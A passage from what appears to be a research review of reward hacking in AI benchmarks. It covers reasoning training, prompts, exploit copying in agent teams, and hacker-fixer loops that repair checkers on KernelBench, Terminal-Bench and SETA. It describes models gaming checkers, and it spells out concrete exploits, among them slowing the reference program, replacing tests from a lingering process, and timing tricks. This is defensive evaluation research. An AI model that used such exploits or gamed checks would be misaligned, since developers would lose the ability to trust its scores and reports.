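#### Training and reasoning effort

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open-weight models to study the effect of training. In each pair, the second model was a version of the first with further training that included reinforcement learning on reasoning. The second model cheated more in all four pairs, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. The increase was smallest for a pair of Olmo models, in which the first model had already learned from other models' written reasoning.

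Averaged over the models, the exploit rate rose with reasoning training in all but one setting. The average increase was 43% in the non-coding settings and 301% in the coding ones, perhaps because much of the training used coding problems. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, since the models without reasoning training had more trouble getting far enough in the data-entry setting to cheat.

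In one of the pairs, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, R1's exploit rate was 56% higher. On the Reward Hacking Benchmark, R1-Zero's rate was about 23 times V3's. These results don't conflict, because R1 and R1-Zero are different models, but it would not be safe to use either figure to adjust the rates on another benchmark.

Reasoning effort, or how much a model writes to itself before acting, also affects the rate. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran six models at low and high effort. All six cheated more overall at high effort, though the error bars overlapped for three of them. Yet each model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced cheating. In the sales setting, more reasoning lowered the Claude models' rates but raised those of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An evaluator can therefore change a model's rate by changing its reasoning effort, which many reports don't mention. GPT-5 mini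 also cheated more at higher effort on the logic puzzles about trains.

### Rules that work on some models

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also tested two additions to the prompt. The first let models opt out of impossible tasks, for example by skipping them or stopping the run. It greatly reduced cheating by OpenAI's and xAI's models, but made no difference or slightly increased cheating by the others. In the data-entry setting, it brought every model's cheating rate below 3% except Grok 4's, which fell to 7%. It was less effective on the programming problems.

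The second addition was an instruction not to use the particular exploit under study. It lowered the exploit rate of every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Cheating almost disappeared in the sales setting but fell only modestly on the programming problems. The effect would probably be smaller on an ordinary benchmark, because evaluators can't forbid a specific exploit they don't know about.

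Roth, Bercovich and Efroni tested models on terminal tasks with a planted solution folder and found that a warning about an unspecified vulnerability lowered four models' exploit rates but raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Gemini's rate was 1.4 times GPT-5.6 Sol's under ordinary instructions and 3.8 times with the warning, so the ratio between two models' exploit rates depends on the prompt.

On Cybench, Kouremetis and colleagues gave 22 models the same 23 challenges under three prompts of increasing strictness. The strictest prompt greatly reduced cheating on average, but four models cheated more. With only 23 runs per model under each prompt, one or two more runs with cheating could easily be chance.

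The remaining cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the evaluation's infrastructure. A stricter prompt can change which loopholes models use as well as how often they cheat. But the effect can be small. When METR asked o3 not to cheat on the fine-tuning task, it still planned to cheat in most runs.

### When agents see how others passed

Instructions can change the exploit rate even if they don't mention cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, about 80% of which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The tasks were LiveCodeBench problems from ImpossibleBench with one wrong expected value in the visible tests, so no correct solution could pass. All agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified.

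When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Agents in teams cheated more because they were told, in a sentence of the team instructions, that the system accepts a submission if its code passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated (44%). Without the sentence, 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record cheated (6%).

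The sentence about scoring doesn't permit cheating, and a similar sentence would be true of many coding benchmarks. Two evaluators could therefore use the same tasks and the same rule against cheating but get very different exploit rates because only one tells the model how scoring works.

After the first round, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, with each submission labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents with an accepted exploit in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Part of this gap may come from differences between the problems. If a problem has an easy exploit, more agents will cheat in the first round, and more would probably have cheated later even without seeing an example.

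Vaid avoided this difficulty in another experiment by planting zero, one, two or three accepted exploits in the record.

| Model | No exploit in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |

A single example produced most of the effect. The share of Luna's agents that cheated rose much less than the share in the live teams, which went from 4% to 94%, because 44% of Luna's agents cheated even without an example.

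#### Permission or a method to copy?

An agent that sees an accepted exploit gets working code and a hint that the evaluator tolerates it. In the earlier formula, the code mainly raises f, the chance of finding the loophole, and the "accepted" label may raise u, the chance of using it. Vaid tried to separate these two effects by changing one feature of the record at a time.

Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance, without changing the code, reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, 81 of 84 agents cheated with the full record, 74 without the labels, and 68 without the sentence about acceptance. A statement admitting that the test was faulty cut GPT-4.1's rate from 86% to 44%, but Luna's only from 95% to 81%. Signs of approval therefore affect copying, but most of Luna's copying persisted when any one of them was missing.

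A stricter reviewer didn't stop agents from copying exploits either. An AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 exploits, but 59 (34%) of the 172 agents who then saw those exploits in the record still cheated.

Agents copied exploits written by other agents more often (48 of 84 cases) than exploits written by the experimenters (11 of 84). They also copied an exploit more often when the record attributed it to a teammate (84 of 84) than to the agent itself (72 of 84).

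One warning from an honest agent in the team chat cut the number of cheating agents from 54 of 84 to 18 when the record had no labels. But once the record showed the exploit as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

The effect of an example can carry over to the next task. Some agents went straight on to a second problem in the same conversation, this time with nothing in the record. Of those that had seen an accepted exploit on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. Evaluators who run several tasks in one conversation could therefore get a different rate from those who start a new conversation for each task.

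In its largest experiment, *Causal Evidence* put agents in networks of 256, with one planted cheater in each and no labels on the submissions. Whether cheating spread apparently depended on the task. On the first problem, it rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the planted exploit to 30% three rounds later. On the second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

#### What this means for scaffolds

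Most benchmarks run agents alone. Ordinary differences between scaffolds had little effect on GPT-5 in tests by Gabor and colleagues, or on the two models that BaitBench reran.

Vaid's results suggest that a single undetected exploit could have a large effect on later runs if the scaffold shows agents previously accepted work, as SOL-ExecBench's does. But those results come from problems that no agent could pass honestly, and agents with an honest way to pass might copy much less.

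### Does a loophole that tempts one model tempt them all?

If model and checker effects simply added up, evaluators could correct for the choice of model. They could work out how much more one model cheats than another on a shared set of tasks, and apply the same adjustment everywhere. One version of this idea uses odds, the chance of cheating divided by the chance of not cheating:

odds of an exploit = model's tendency × loophole's pull

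On this account, a change that makes an exploit more tempting multiplies every model's odds of using it by the same factor. Models also rank in the same order on every benchmark, because a model with a stronger tendency to exploit checkers always has higher odds of doing so.

The Reward Hacking Benchmark fits the second prediction well. The eight models with the highest exploit rates rank in the same order in all four of its task families. But those families had similar environments and similar loopholes, such as skipping a step or reading a leaked answer.

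Vaid's results with planted records don't fit the first prediction. One accepted exploit in the records multiplied the odds of cheating by about 7 for GPT-5.6 Terra, 30 for Luna and 62 for GPT-4.1. These factors are imprecise because each percentage is based on 78 agents, but GPT-4.1 also went from cheating slightly less than Terra without an example to cheating much more with one.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, even when the record contained an accepted exploit. It reported the faulty test in all 84 of those runs, so it evidently noticed the problem. In *Truthgate*, with a different prompt and no teammates, it cheated on 5.6% of tasks with the same kind of faulty test, so its exploit rate is not a fixed property of the model.

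Other models from the same developers may also respond differently. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied exploits from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Ability could explain some of that gap, because a model that can't get a copied exploit to work will also appear to copy less.

The strongest evidence that models rank differently on different loopholes comes from the loopholes planted in text games. o3 used the solution file more often than GLM-5.1 did, but GLM-5.1 read the file with its opponent's instructions in most runs, and o3 never opened it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate of all 12 models for exploiting bugs and the highest for adding text to what its opponent saw.

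So the effects seem to add up reasonably well when the loopholes are similar, but not when they are of different kinds. A fair comparison between two benchmarks needs the same models, prompts and scaffold on both, with separate results for each model. An average can hide a serious loophole if only one model uses it. A designer who had tested those text games only with o3 would have concluded that the opponent's instructions were safe to leave in the folder.

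## What repairing a checker does to the exploit rate

Two benchmarks usually differ in their tasks as well as their checkers, so it is hard to attribute a gap between their exploit rates to either one. A repair changes only the checker or the environment around it. If the same model attacks the same tasks before and after the repair, and fewer exploits earn credit afterwards, the old set-up was part of the cause. CVE-Bench's repairs, the patches tested with BenchJack and the defences on the Reward Hacking Benchmark were experiments of this kind. Two studies from 2026 automated the repairs and measured their effect on honest work as well as on exploits. In both, the exploits were elicited rather than spontaneous.

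### A hacker, a fixer and a solver

Zhong and colleagues use three AI agents in what they call a hacker-fixer loop.

1. **Attack.** The hacker tries to earn full credit without doing the task. It has three attempts, and each new attempt can draw on summaries of the failed ones. If all three fail, the loop stops.
2. **Repair.** The fixer studies the successful attack and edits the checker or the environment to block it.
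3. **Confirm.** The solver attempts the task honestly under the edited checker. If it passes, the edit stays. If it fails, the loop discards the edit and the fixer tries again with a record of what went wrong.

The loop runs up to ten times per task, and each accepted repair becomes the next target. Fixers also put general repairs into a shared store, so a repair found on one task can protect others.

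Gemini 3 Flash served as both the hacker and the fixer. It is weaker than the models that later tested the repairs, but for the first eight rounds it could read the checker's code, which helped it find exploits that other attackers missed. On one KernelBench task, the score was the reference program's running time divided by the submission's running time. The hacker slowed down the reference program instead of speeding up its own, and recorded a speedup of 93,862 times. None of 49 attempts without access to the code found this exploit.

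### From 62% to zero, and from 50% to 39%

Zhong and colleagues then had stronger models attack the repaired checkers without seeing the code. In guided attacks, the model received a description of a publicly reported exploit, while in unguided attacks it had to find its own.

| Benchmark and attacker | Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Guided | 62% | 0% |
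| KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Unguided | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, Claude Opus 4.7 | Unguided | 61% | 0% |
| Terminal-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Guided | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Unguided | 39% | 17% |

The KernelBench percentages all come from one task, multiplying square matrices. The 62% is out of 133 attacks, about nine for each of 15 reported exploits, and each unguided figure is out of 49. An attack counted as a success if the checker reported at least a 12-fold speedup, so a smaller faked speedup counted as a failure.

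The Terminal-Bench percentages cover 77 tasks. Each task had one attempt at each of eight reported exploits and three unguided attempts. An attempt counted as a success if it passed the checker. The unguided rate fell from 31.5% to 12.7% after excluding passes that a model grader judged to be honest solutions.

The KernelBench comparison isolates the effect of repairing the checker unusually well. The attackers never saw the checker or its verdicts, so the researchers collected the submissions once and scored the same files with every version of the checker. The whole fall in the exploit rate therefore comes from a drop in s, the chance that an exploit earns credit.

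### Is a shared checker easier to repair?

The repairs may have worked so much better on KernelBench because all its tasks use the same checker, while each Terminal-Bench task has its own tests. The researchers tested the final KernelBench checker on the matrix task, but its repairs came from 13 other tasks. Bercovich and colleagues also point out that exploits specific to one task are harder to patch than exploits of shared software.

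But when Zhong and colleagues repaired the matrix task's checker without the shared store, Gemini 3.1 Pro still succeeded in only 2% of guided attacks and no unguided ones. Sharing mattered much more when the hacker couldn't read the checker's code. The guided success rate was then 52% without the store and 6% with it.

The Terminal-Bench results don't fit the explanation well either. The eight exploits reported there attack programs that many checkers rely on, such as the command shell or Python, rather than the tests for any particular task. If separate checkers were the main obstacle, shared repairs should have worked best against these exploits. Instead, the guided rate fell by about a fifth and the unguided rate by more than half.

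A better explanation for the guided attacks is that the tests ran on the agent's machine, a weakness that also defeated the patches against BenchJack. The most successful exploit left a program running that waited for the tests to arrive and then replaced them. It worked in 87% of attempts before the repairs and 73% afterwards. On KernelBench, by contrast, the researchers scored only the submitted file, so an agent couldn't leave anything else behind.

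### Can weaker models repair checkers against stronger ones?

Zeng and colleagues moved the checker to a clean machine before starting the loop, and copied over only the files the task was supposed to produce. On KernelBench the checker still has to run the submitted kernel, so they also moved the timer out of the kernel's process. GPT-5.6 Luna then repaired the checkers for Terminal-Bench and SETA, and GPT-5.6 Terra repaired KernelBench's, in up to 15 rounds. The attackers were three stronger models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

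This study added informed attacks, in which the attacker could read the current checker's code. Each range below runs from the least to the most successful of the three attackers.

| Benchmark | Attack | Original | Clean machine | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, 102 tasks | Unguided | 23–70% | 20–30% | 8–12% |
| | Guided | 23–95% | 3–18% | 1–5% |
| | Informed | 82–99% | 78–96% | 40–63% |
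| KernelBench, 53 tasks | Unguided | 51–93% | 0–3% | 0–2% |
| | Guided | 28–89% | 0–4% | 0–1% |
| | Informed | 64–98% | 74–97% | 44–81% |
| SETA, 155 tasks | Unguided | 69–90% | 47–63% | 20–35% |
| | Guided | 38–99% | 3–39% | 2–16% |
| | Informed | 81–99% | 87–95% | 66–74% |

The percentages are shares of attempts, with three attempts per task. An attempt counted if GPT-5.6 Sol judged it to be an exploit and it earned full credit or, on KernelBench, a reported tenfold speedup. Sol also judged its own attacks.

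The clean machine alone stopped most guided attacks on Terminal-Bench, which supports the view that control of the machine was the main problem. With it in place, unguided attacks still succeeded in 20–30% of attempts on Terminal-Bench and 47–63% on SETA, but in almost none on KernelBench. Much of that gap probably comes from using a separate checker for each task, because weak tests then have to be repaired one task at a time. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the researchers chose Terminal-Bench and SETA tasks that models could already exploit.

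Against informed attackers, KernelBench was no safer than Terminal-Bench. Any loophole that remains in a shared checker still affects every task.

The weaker models' repairs worked well against stronger attackers who couldn't see the checker, but much less well against those who could. After the repairs, attackers who could see the checker still succeeded at least once on 59–72% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 75–91% of the KernelBench tasks. The repairs seem to have made loopholes harder to find (a lower f in the earlier formula) more often than they removed them (L = 0). This matters for public benchmarks because a model may have seen the checker's code in training or be able to download it.

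More rounds of repair lowered the exploit rate, but with diminishing returns. Opus 5's informed success rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 96% on the clean machine to 77% after two rounds and 63% after fifteen. When the hacker in the loop couldn't read the checker, the final rate was 91%. The full process cost about $1.45 per task in model fees.

One KernelBench task, averaging the values in a large array, shows how a new exploit can follow each repair. The first attack overwrote the saved reference answers with zeros and returned zeros. Later attacks included reading the saved answers, altering the reference program, and returning correct results during the correctness check but zeros during timing. The fixer then checked the output of every timed run. In response, the hacker computed the answer once and returned a stored copy, which worked because every timed run used the same input. After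 the fifth repair, the hacker failed three times and the loop classified the checker as robust. Opus 5 then found another exploit. It did the calculation on the main processor, while the timer measured only the graphics chip.

### When a repair rejects honest work

A checker's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong submissions it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of correct submissions it rejects. A checker that rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero, and so an exploit rate of zero. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* describes a similar case, in which an open-source program for checking structured commands accepted none of 80 faulty commands, but only because it couldn't read any of them.

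The zeros for KernelBench in the hacker-fixer study needed a correction for this reason. The loop's final checker rejected every honest solution from both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7. The fixers had blocked the standard function for loading custom kernels along with the exploits, although the task instructions show that function as an example. The solver did not detect this because, to save time, Zhong and colleagues had used a fixed reference solution on this benchmark, and it never called the function.

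The researchers then showed the fixer a rejected honest solution and asked it to relax the checker. The relaxed checker accepted 98% of Gemini's honest solutions and 92% of Opus's, and the attacks still failed. The checker from the fifth round had accepted only 5% of Gemini's guided attacks, largely because it rejected nearly everything, including every honest solution. After it was relaxed in the same way, it accepted 41% of the attacks.

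Over-strict checks can also distort comparisons between models. Before any repairs, the checker accepted 98% of Gemini's honest solutions and 90% of Opus's. After the eleventh round, the uncorrected checker accepted 94% of Gemini's but only 22% of Opus's. Opus tended to manage a mathematics library directly, in a way that failed when the checker ran each trial in a new thread.

On Terminal-Bench the solver was a model, which should catch more such mistakes, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest pass rate still fell from 76% to 65%. In one task, agents had to debug a logistic regression, a common statistical model. The fixer added a test that compared the program's gradients with a reference. The test caught faked results, but it also rejected honest solutions that had changed the quantity being minimised. Another task couldn't be repaired because it required agents to overwrite a file several times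 before deleting it, and inside the task's container the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

Zeng and colleagues used three safeguards: a review of each edit, a replay of known honest solutions and a fresh honest attempt. With all three, Opus 5's honest pass rate on Terminal-Bench barely changed, from 93% to 91%. Without them, it fell to 71%. The informed attack rate was 63% with the safeguards and 58% without them, so judging by that rate alone would have favored the worse checker. On SETA, honest pass rates fell by 4 to 8 percentage points even with the safeguards. Repairs may lower honest pass rates more than these figures show, because the researchers left out tasks whose reference solution failed after the move to a clean machine.

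Models may tend to write checkers that are too strict. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had seven existing agent tools and one of their own write checkers for 33 Terminal-Bench tasks, all using the same model. With every tool, more than half of the reference solutions failed, sometimes because the tool hadn't produced a working checker. Official checkers were more often too lenient. On the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, 91 of the 158 suspected flaws that survived review made the checker too lenient, and 29 made it too strict.

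Some designers already test for both mistakes. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, attacked its own checkers and tested each new check against the attack and the reference solutions. KernelBench shows that testing against reference solutions may not be enough, since other honest solutions can work differently.

### A lower exploit rate with a worse score

Suppose a model makes 1,000 runs on a benchmark. It solves the task correctly in 600, makes an honest mistake in 300 and attempts an exploit in 100, so its score should be 60%. All three checkers below reject every honest mistake.

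| | Original checker | Strict repair | Careful repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted, of 600 | 570 | 480 | 570 |
| Exploits accepted, of 100 | 60 | 4 | 4 |
| False rejection rate | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| False acceptance rate, of 400 wrong submissions | 15% | 1% | 1% |
| Successful exploits, share of all runs | 6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Score | 63% | 48.4% | 57.4% |
| Wrong verdicts | 90 | 124 | 34 |

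Both repairs cut the exploit rate by a factor of 15. But the strict repair makes the score less accurate, moving it from 3 points too high to 11.6 points too low. It also produces more wrong verdicts than the original checker. The original score is close to the truth partly because that checker's two kinds of error cancel out.

Whether a repair is worthwhile also depends on how often models try to cheat. On Terminal-Bench, Zhong and colleagues' repairs blocked 22.5 more of every 100 unguided attacks, but 10.9 fewer of every 100 honest attempts passed. If accepting an attack is as bad as rejecting a correct solution, and the lost passes were all correct solutions, the repairs reduce wrong verdicts only when more than about a third of runs are attacks. For Zeng and colleagues' repairs, with Opus 5 as attacker and solver, the threshold is about 3%. The studies used different tasks and models,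 so the two thresholds don't directly compare the methods. A developer who uses the benchmark for training might tolerate more false rejections, because a model can learn to repeat an exploit that earns credit.

Repairs can also make a checker accept more solutions. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. In 57% of these, the instructions and the tests disagreed. One task's tests required the agent to leave a database file unchanged, which the instructions hadn't mentioned. Other repairs fixed broken downloads or raised limits on time and memory.

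Buchanan and colleagues report that accuracy rose by more than 10 percentage points, but this can't be the typical gain, because the line they fitted to the results of 19 agents implies that an agent scoring 60% before the repairs would score about 64.5% afterwards. No agent moved more than three places in the ranking. Terminal-Bench has since adopted a rule that old runs need regrading whenever its maintainers close a loophole or relax an over-strict checker.
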